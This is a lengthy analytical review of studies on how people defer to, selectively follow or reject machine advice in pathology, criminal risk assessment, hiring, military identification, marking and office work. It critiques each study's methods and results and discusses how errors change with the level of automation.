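The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects. Experts estimated percentages of tumour cells, first alone and later with an AI's estimates. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half of the images in each round, the experts faced a ten-second countdown.

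They counted a case as automation bias when an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which gave a rate of 7%. An answer was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. For anchoring, they used a regression to measure how closely the experts' final estimates followed their own first estimates and the AI's. The experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

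Much of this influence was helpful. Without a countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as evidence that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But the experts did not know which estimates were poor, so they had reason to give all of them some weight.

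The regression probably also overstates the AI's influence. If an expert ignored the AI and judged each image afresh in the second round, the regression could still give the AI a positive weight, because the expert's new estimates and the AI's estimates would both tend to be high for images with many tumour cells. To separate this correlation from anchoring, the study would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

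The same event can also count towards both measures. Suppose 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and an expert's first estimate is 30%. The AI suggests 10%, and the expert settles on 20%. That is only halfway to the AI's figure, but it crosses the 25% line, so the study counts it as automation bias. A shift from 60% to 50% would have been just as large in percentage points, but the study would not have counted it as automation bias.

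This helps explain the results for time pressure. Experts abandoned correct answers 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. With so few cases, the rise in error could be due to chance.

Experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. For these comparisons, Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI's estimate would still count as relying on it to some extent.

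### Judging before or after the advice

Catalonia uses a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The system gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would decide better if they had to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

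In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain judged three criminal cases. The seven witness statements in each case all pointed towards innocence or all towards guilt, and participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating of low or high from a fictitious AI system, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The researchers did not reveal its error rate.

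One group judged each case, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave a final judgement without the rating on the screen. In the case where the AI was wrong, these shares of participants gave the rating that the witness statements supported:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
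| First step | 66.2%, before seeing the AI's rating | 34.2%, with the AI's rating on the screen |
| Second step | 43.2%, with the AI's rating on the screen | 36.8%, after the AI's rating had gone |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were far more accurate, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it. Their correct answers fell from 49 to 32, or 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Recording a correct judgement first did not reliably protect people from wrong advice.

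With the AI's wrong rating on the screen, only 25 of the 150 participants (17%) ended up agreeing with it, while 67 (45%) chose "medium". Counting only the wrong recommendations accepted would suggest little automation bias, even though the wrong advice had spoiled many correct judgements. Anchoring predicts answers that fall between the evidence and the advice, but such answers could also reflect reasonable doubt, since participants did not know how often the AI was wrong and might have taken its disagreement as a sign that they had missed something.

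When the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped. Of the people who had seen it, 63.2% judged both cases correctly without the rating on the screen, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and gave their own estimates of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. The harm from wrong advice reappeared, but the benefit from correct advice did not. When the witness statements pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for those who had not. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Again, judging first gave no significant advantage once both groups had seen the wrong advice.

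Agudo and colleagues cite two experiments with more encouraging results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and participants were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Buçinca and colleagues found that people choosing ingredients to replace in a meal followed wrong AI advice less often if they had first made their own choice. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether having officials judge first would improve an agency's final decisions. Doing so would at least record their initial estimates, which are needed to calculate the weight of advice and are not recorded when officials only confirm or modify a rating.

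### Score bands and cut-offs

An anchor need not be an exact number. Van Rooy imagines a policymaker whose software suggests a park, a commercial centre or apartments for a site, and who leans towards whichever option comes first. Calling this anchoring stretches the term, because the first option on a list is not a value to adjust from. A score band such as "high risk" is closer to the original meaning, because it suggests a range of probabilities even if it does not state one.

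The range a risk label suggests may be badly wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend. "High" may be accurate compared with other prisoners, but an official who takes it to mean "more likely than not" starts from above 50%, and could adjust that estimate down a long way and still be well above 18%. The officials who use RisCanvi probably do not know the figure, because the system does not display it. They reportedly disagree with its assessment only 3.2% of the time, but without their unaided judgements we cannot tell how much of that agreement is due to anchoring.

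Bands also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Suppose the benefits office's software scores claimants from 0 to 100 and labels anyone at 60 or above "high risk". The official sees different labels for claimants who score 59 and 60, but the same label for claimants who score 60 and 95.

Researchers can measure the label's effect on real decisions by comparing cases just below such a cut-off with cases just above it, a method called a regression-discontinuity design. For example, officials might suspend payments to 20% of claimants who score 59 and 35% of those who score 60, while elsewhere on the scale each extra point raises the suspension rate by only one percentage point. The difference in score would then explain about one percentage point of the 15-point jump, and the label and whatever comes with it would explain the other 14 or so.

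The design can fill some of the gaps left by laboratory experiments because it uses officials' actual decisions, and researchers do not need to know which decisions were right or what the officials would have thought without the software. But it measures the effect only near the cut-off, so the result might not apply to a claimant who scores 95. It can also mislead if staff who enter the data know the cut-off and can push a claimant's score across it.

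Even a reliable jump may have causes other than anchoring. If the office requires a written justification for continuing to pay anyone in the high-risk band, officials may stop payments to avoid the paperwork. They may also fear blame if a claimant with that label turns out to have committed fraud. If they do not see the underlying score, the label can also give them useful information. Evidence of anchoring would be stronger if the office showed the exact score beside the band and attached no rules or penalties to the label. Officials would then learn nothing new from the words "high risk" and would have no good reason to treat a score of 60 very differently from a score of 59.

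## Selective use and distrust of machine advice

Officials sometimes reject machine advice or follow it selectively. One official may disregard a "high risk" label because they distrust the software, while another may take it seriously only when it confirms an existing suspicion. Both are using their own judgement, but neither reliably catches the software's errors.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that would have improved the decision. It is the opposite of automation bias, in which an official accepts the software's mistakes regardless of who the claimant is. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. The mistakes then depend on the claimant, because the official catches the software's errors about people they sympathise with and misses the same errors about people they suspect.

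An overall override rate can hide selective use of machine advice. Suppose a benefits office's software recommends stopping payments to 100 claimants with Dutch surnames and 100 with Moroccan surnames, and is wrong equally often about both groups. An official overrides 20 of the recommendations against claimants with Dutch surnames and four of those against claimants with Moroccan surnames. The overall override rate is 12%, but the rates for the two groups are 20% and 4%.

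### Three experiments with Dutch school boards

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. They based their scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a human resources officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation,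 so participants had to decide which source to believe.

The first experiment, in February 2020, had 605 participants from the general public, who were realistic decision-makers for this task because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. Among those who saw an algorithm's scores, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who saw human experts' scores. About four in five in each group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

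The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, again found no significant difference (10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the human experts). It also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the rest, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when her name was El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name.

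The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Of the participants, 4.8% followed the algorithm, significantly fewer than the 8.6% who followed the human experts. Participants were also less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when her name was El Amrani (5.0%) than when it was Dutch (8.3%).

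These are the shares of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| | Algorithm's score | Human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Public, Dutch name | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| Public, Moroccan name | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, Dutch name | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Civil servants, Moroccan name | 2.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that members of the public adhered selectively to both kinds of advice. The evidence that they did so with algorithmic advice is thin. Across both kinds of advice, the effect of the teacher's name is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Nearly all of that effect came from people who saw human experts' scores. Among those who saw an algorithm's scores, 23 of 216 dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name and 22 of 189 dismissed El Amrani. The difference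 in the name's effect between the two kinds of advice was not significant, so the results do not establish that algorithmic advice keeps people from acting on their stereotypes.

The design also cannot separate selective adherence from plain discrimination. El Amrani always had the lowest score, and some participants might have dismissed her whatever her score was. Testing whether her name made people give the score more weight would have required a group that saw the same names and evaluations without scores.

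Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' different behaviour mainly to the scandal. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and human experts was smaller and not significant (6.9% and 8.8%). But civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since the survey invitation came from a panel linked to the government. If so, their answers might be a poor guide to how they treat files at work. Even if the scandal did make them more careful, a single survey cannot show how long that lasted.

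### What one visible conflict can test

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias in any of the three experiments, but they tested for it only by asking whether people followed an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. A benefits official who approved recommendations from software as readily as those from colleagues would show no bias on this test, yet would still let the software's errors through.

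The contradicting evidence was also easy to see, because the written evaluation was in the same table as the score. Participants could therefore show strong automation bias but had little opportunity to show the weak form, in which people never look at the contradicting evidence.

Each participant in the Dutch experiments made a single decision and had no other task competing for their attention, unlike participants in the flight simulations that produced complacency. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether an official who has approved hundreds of routine recommendations will check the next one against the file. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

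The experiments also do not establish algorithm aversion among members of the public. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show whether participants were wrong to override the score. If participants believed the 95% accuracy figure, they had a strong reason to follow the score. But they overrode human experts just as often, which suggests that they preferred a written account of a teacher's work to a number from any source.

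### Hiring and lending professionals

To identify algorithm aversion, researchers need a task in which following the machine would have produced better results. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with such a task by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

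The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants, who did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The applicants also received a loan that tripled in value, and could repay as much of the proceeds as they liked. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The human resources professionals tried to hire whoever had done more sums, while the bankers tried to lend to whoever would repay more, and their pay depended on the results. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

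About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals chose no better than chance without AI, and that having AI did not help. According to the full report, bankers who had the generic AI received an average of 110 points back on a loan of 100, but would have received 120 if they had always followed its advice. Human resources professionals hired people who had done 60 sums, while the people the generic AI chose had done 65. The fair AI would also have beaten the professionals,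 by a smaller margin. Not following advice that would have improved their choices fits the definition of algorithm aversion, but the professionals might have ignored a human adviser too, and the experiment had no group with human advice.

The team's summaries seem inconsistent about how often the professionals followed the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored" it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they followed it in 55% of cases.

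The AI graded every applicant, and professionals chose between applicants in pairs. Even when the two grades were two steps apart, the largest difference, professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, because each pair offers only two choices. We would expect a rate of 55% if professionals followed the AI in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the other nine.

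Even this weak influence changed who got chosen, because the generic AI's advice was consistently biased in the same direction. Without AI, male professionals chose women slightly more often than men, other things being equal, but with the generic AI they chose men more often. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Professionals gave the discriminatory advice as much weight as the fair advice, despite the researchers' warning.

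The abstract also reports that professionals tended to endorse advice that matched their own discriminatory preferences. This pattern can arise without selective adherence, because agreeing with advice is different from being influenced by it. Suppose that a banker without AI picks the German in 60% of pairs that contain a German and an Italian, and that a recommendation raises either applicant's chances by five percentage points. The banker will agree with the AI 65% of the time when it recommends the German but only 45% when it recommends the Italian, even though the advice has the same influence in both cases.

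The detailed results look much like this example. Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred Germans or men chose them more often, but these preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prejudice persists when people receive AI advice, even when the advice is fair, but weak evidence that they use the advice selectively.

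None of these professionals took part as an official. They chose between strangers for a few euros, with no case file to read and no applicant who could appeal. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Asking officials how much they rely on software may not reveal much, because Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much professionals said they relied on the AI and how closely they followed it.

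### West Point cadets and the public

Future army officers may have to act on machine advice about whom to attack. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. In the five easier of the ten rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

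In those easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after statistical adjustment for differences between participants.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but note that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, even if it is sometimes wrong. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but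 it cannot account for every other difference between students at one American academy and young people in nine countries.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, and concludes that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The figure is probably much too high. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would mean that participants rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of cadets who could identify most of the aircraft themselves. The count probably includes everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even those whose answer already matched the advice.

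The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Neither factor significantly affected the public's responses.

### The same mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the AI label in a task with a clear correct answer. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The versions differed only in whether the mark was attributed to an AI system or a colleague.

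The mark was always wrong. A list told teachers which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one version and then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

| | Average distance, AI label | Average distance, human label |
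|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.58 points | 1.38 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.81 points | 1.93 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.20 points, or about 14%, before adjustment. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%, their headline figure. When the mark was too lenient, the difference between labels was not significant.

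The label accounted for only a small part of the error. The suggested mark of 5 was three points too harsh, and teachers on average corrected only about half of that error even when they thought a colleague had made it, although the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out. Some of the remaining error may be due to anchoring on the 5, but the experiment had no group that marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark.

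Goulas and colleagues explain the result by how teachers perceived the AI. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The percentages sum to more than 100 because the perceptions overlap. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent. The gap in ratings was smaller for harsh marks, so strictness may have made the AI seem more able, though still not better than a human grader.

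The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, but not among those who rated them lower. The estimates for some groups of teachers overlap, so this is not firm evidence that skilled users defer more, but it does count against assuming that they defer less. In the West Point study, knowledge of AI and experience with it also did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

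### What decides between deference, selection and refusal

The AI label does not have a consistent effect. It made no significant difference to members of the Dutch public or to the cadets, but it made Dutch civil servants less likely to follow advice and Greek teachers more likely to leave a harsh mark partly uncorrected. An agency therefore cannot assume that its officials will defer to a tool, or distrust it, because it is a machine.

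How easily people can see contradicting evidence probably matters more. Most of the Dutch participants sided with a written evaluation over the score shown next to it. Participants in the flight simulations often followed a wrong instruction when they had to look away from another task to check it. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give officials the same wrong recommendation with the employer's letter either open on the screen or three clicks away.

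People's confidence in their own judgement also seems to matter, whether or not it is justified. The pathology experts who were most confident in their unaided estimates relied least on the AI. The hiring and lending professionals chose no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at an average of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 4. They received no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn that the AI was doing better. Many officials may also lack feedback. For example, an official who wrongly continues a payment may never hear about the case again.

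Two results suggest that reputation can make people rely more or less on a tool they have never used. Cadets sensibly gave more weight to advisers that had been extensively tested. The scandal may have made Dutch civil servants warier of an unrelated algorithm, which would be a mistake if that algorithm were accurate.

The content of the advice also matters. The Greek result suggests that officials might be slower to correct software that is too hard on claimants than a colleague who is too hard on them. In a benefits office, those errors would be wrongful stops, which do the most harm. But marking an exercise is very different from stopping someone's income, and nobody should assume the pattern holds for benefit decisions until it has been tested on them.

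The same official can also defer to machine advice, follow it selectively and refuse it on the same day. For example, an official with 200 recommendations to review might approve 190 without opening the files and find contradicting evidence in the other ten. In those ten cases, the official might trust the evidence over the software only when they sympathise with the claimant.

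## Whether the biases grow as automation increases

Most of the experiments described so far kept the machine's role fixed and varied something else, such as its reliability or whether its advice carried an AI label. To find out whether people's errors grow with automation, researchers have to keep the task the same and vary how much of it the machine does.

### A bias for each level

Van Rooy argues that the kind of error changes as the level rises, and pairs each of the five levels with the biases most likely to appear there. Each pairing comes with an imagined policy decision:

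| Level | Likely biases | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offers options | Anchoring, confirmation bias, availability heuristic | Software suggests several uses for a building site |
| 2. Acts on approval | Overconfidence, automation bias | Software proposes a new traffic-light system |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Status quo bias, omission bias | Software updates environmental rules as new data arrive |
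| 4. Acts, then informs | Hindsight bias, automation bias | Software starts a new vaccination strategy |
| 5. Acts alone | Loss of familiarity with the task | Software adjusts interest rates |

Confirmation bias means favouring what fits one's existing beliefs, and selective adherence is a form of it. The availability heuristic makes an event seem more likely when examples come easily to mind. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning an outcome, that one saw it coming.

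Omission bias means preferring harm caused by inaction to harm caused by one's own action. An official shows it when they doubt a scheduled stop to payments but let it go ahead because cancelling it would make them responsible for any overpayment. If they never notice that the stop is wrong, they make an omission error instead.

Some pairings of bias and automation level follow from how the levels work. Nobody can favour the first option on a list when the software presents only one, and reluctance to act does more damage when the software goes ahead by default. Other pairings are less certain. Van Rooy expects status quo bias to keep people from using a veto, but for a claimant the status quo is the monthly payment, so an official who dislikes change might veto a decision to stop it.

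Van Rooy's paper is a review with no new data, so its pairing of biases with automation levels rests on argument and invented cases. The pairing is also inconsistent. The list of cases places anchoring at level one and overconfidence at level two, but a later passage places them at levels two and three. Van Rooy writes that automation bias tends to increase with the level of automation, yet also suggests that a veto at level three can reduce it. At level five no official decides the case, so nobody can show automation bias except perhaps the managers who supervise the system.

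Errors can also increase with the level of automation even when officials behave as before. Suppose the benefits office's software proposes 100 stops a week, ten of them wrong. The official has time to open 60 files, which include six of the wrong stops, and catches three of those six. At level two, the three they miss take effect and the 40 unopened proposals wait. At level three, the 40 unopened stops also take effect. Four of them are wrong, so the total rises to seven wrongful stops. The official checked just as carefully at both levels, but bias would appear to have more than doubled in a study that counted only wrongful stops.

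### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, explain its hypothesis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They expect more automation to help people more while the machine works and to hurt them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Other researchers call it the routine-failure trade-off.

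The meta-analysis gave manual work a rank of zero and ranked the automated versions in each experiment from least to most automated. This was possible because the versions in every experiment could be put in order, unlike Programs A and B. The researchers then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of versions in which the more automated one ranks higher on the outcome, minus the number in which it ranks lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If the benefits office tests three versions of its software, there are three pairs. If accuracy rises with automation in two pairs and falls in the third, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. It would be 1 if accuracy rose in every pair and −1 if it fell in every pair. Ties require a small correction.

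These were the averages across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the system) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine conditions is well supported, since only one of the 16 experiments had a result in the opposite direction. The drawbacks are less certain. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no difference in four and rose in two. The researchers used one-sided tests. In two-sided tests, neither the fall in awareness nor the fall in performance after a breakdown would have reached the usual 5% threshold.

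Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. A version that halves errors and one that cuts them by a tenth both rank as better, provided the difference is significant. The −0.34 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third.

None of the four outcomes directly measures automation bias. After a breakdown, participants had to do the whole task by hand. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a week with the software offline, when officials know they have to work without it. A wrong recommendation is different because the software still seems to be working. The meta-analysis included commission and omission errors, but it counted them as signs of poor situation awareness, together with direct tests of what people knew, so the −0.29 mixes automation bias with other problems. The results do not cover anchoring.

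### From analysing to choosing

The same researchers looked separately at six experiments in which the automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. The trade-off was sharper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely when automation starts helping to select actions. They think people who choose their own actions stay better informed, which helps them when they have to take over.

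The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because the published results indicate that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis from a small subset of studies, which the researchers chose after seeing the overall results.

If this holds for office work, it matters whether a tool scores a case or recommends an action. An official who sees a risk score of 82 needs to know something about the case to choose between telephoning the claimant, asking for payslips and suspending the payment, whereas one who sees "stop the payment" only has to say yes or no. The office might then do more harm by adding a recommendation to its existing score than by replacing the score with a more elaborate one.

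A tool's level of automation depends on the office's rules as well as the software. If managers require officials to stop every payment with a score above 80, the score determines the action. When a tool reports a finding such as "undeclared earnings confirmed", an official is formally free to choose what to do but may see only one reasonable response.

Crossing the boundary can still reduce errors overall. Suppose that when the software is right, officials decide correctly in 90% of cases with a score and 96% with a recommendation. When it is wrong, they decide correctly in 50% of cases with a score and only 20% with a recommendation. In 1,000 cases, 50 of which the software gets wrong, the two tools would produce these results:

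| | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the software is right (950 cases) | 855 | 912 |
| Correct when the software is wrong (50 cases) | 25 | 10 |
| Total correct | 880 | 922 |

The recommendation gives better results as long as the software is wrong in fewer than about 17% of cases. But it lets through 40 of the software's 50 errors, compared with 25 for the score. An agency that cares most about wrongful stops could reasonably prefer the score, even when the recommendation gives better results overall.

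### Nuclear operators and the meaning of failure

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the meta-analysis applies to professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the tau values that Jamieson and Skraaning report for these four studies were zero. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

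Those zeros are weak evidence that professionals are immune. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. The meta-analysis recorded every non-significant difference as a tie, so a study too small to detect an effect would count as a zero.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation usefully describe complex systems. They cite several airlines that based policies on a fixed hierarchy of levels and later dropped the hierarchy, because pilots combine automated functions in ways that do not form a single scale. They recall a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful and nobody said yes.

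*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to contain it. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the stuck valve.

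Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The valve failed while the software supporting the crew kept working. Awareness was measured by asking operators which plant readings mattered, which an experienced operator might know without having noticed what the readings were. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few real operators, and they consider its relevance to complex workplaces an open question.

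Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more test scenarios, which gave the analysis a good chance of detecting an effect, and still found no significant difference in response time or task performance. That largely answers the objection about sample size. The objection about the valve still matters for automation bias, because the crews did not receive wrong advice. The study is evidence that more automation need not make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it cannot show whether they would have followed software that told them the valve was closed.

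*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) resumed the argument, claiming that researchers define failure too narrowly or too broadly. Most experiments use a sudden, unexplained fault in the automation itself. Skraaning and Jamieson add systemic failures, in which the automation may work as designed but receives false data from a sensor, and breakdowns in interaction, in which the system doesn't show its users what it is doing. The benefits office has a systemic failure when the tax authority's records attach one person's wages to another person with the same name, and the software compares the records correctly but reaches the wrong result.

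Fifteen commentaries followed. Critics repeated the objections to the nuclear study and argued that a few null results cannot refute the trade-off, because it is a tendency that competing tasks strengthen and clear displays weaken. They also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, people had lost track of the situation. But the list cannot show that the risk rises with automation, because it leaves out flights that ended safely and the rate of similar accidents in less automated aircraft. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model had predicted the same effects everywhere, and that its defenders were now adding exceptions.

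Treating the trade-off as a tendency makes it easier to defend but less useful to an agency, which would need to know whether the conditions hold in its own office. The two sides agreed more about method. Many commentators wanted experiments with more realistic failures, and none defended the usual practice of switching the automation off without explanation.

### Experiments with documents, plans and restricted choices

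Few recent experiments vary the machine's role in office work. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) come close in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They gave 206 law students complaints from private lawsuits, with AI-generated highlighting, AI-generated summaries or no AI. Highlighting selects information for the reader to interpret, while a summary also does some of the analysis. The comparison is therefore roughly between the first two stages of automation. Highlighting cut students' time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In this task, moving to the later stage did not bring even the routine benefit that the meta-analysis suggests.

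*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much people took part in the work of an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to carry out a task. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. The 248 participants could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

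Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution. But it did not help them judge when to trust the result, apparently because the agent's wrong plans often looked plausible. In some tasks people made a good plan worse, and taking part also increased mental effort and lowered their confidence. Similarly, an agency that reduced its software's automation from level three to level two might give officials the power to reject proposals without helping them tell which ones to reject.

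*Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested a change similar to the move from level one to level two. Participants made ten rounds of decisions about drones with help from an AI, and the researchers restricted the actions available to some of them. Eventually, these participants could do little except approve the AI's recommendation or wait and let a drone crash. They decided faster and more accurately and found the task less demanding, but felt less autonomous. The paper warns that the gain depends heavily on reliable recommendations, because people tend to follow inaccurate ones too.

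When the software offers so few choices, an error can get through even if the official spots it. Suppose the right response to a mismatch in the wage records is to ask for payslips, but the official can only approve or reject stopping the payment. Rejecting the stop leaves the question of the earnings unresolved, and approving it may cut off an innocent claimant. More training in automation bias would not solve this, because the official still could not ask for payslips.

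*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many systems automate the whole analysis and ask users only whether they agree with a recommendation. Studies of such systems have reached different conclusions about whether experts show automation bias, so the level of automation alone evidently does not determine the result.

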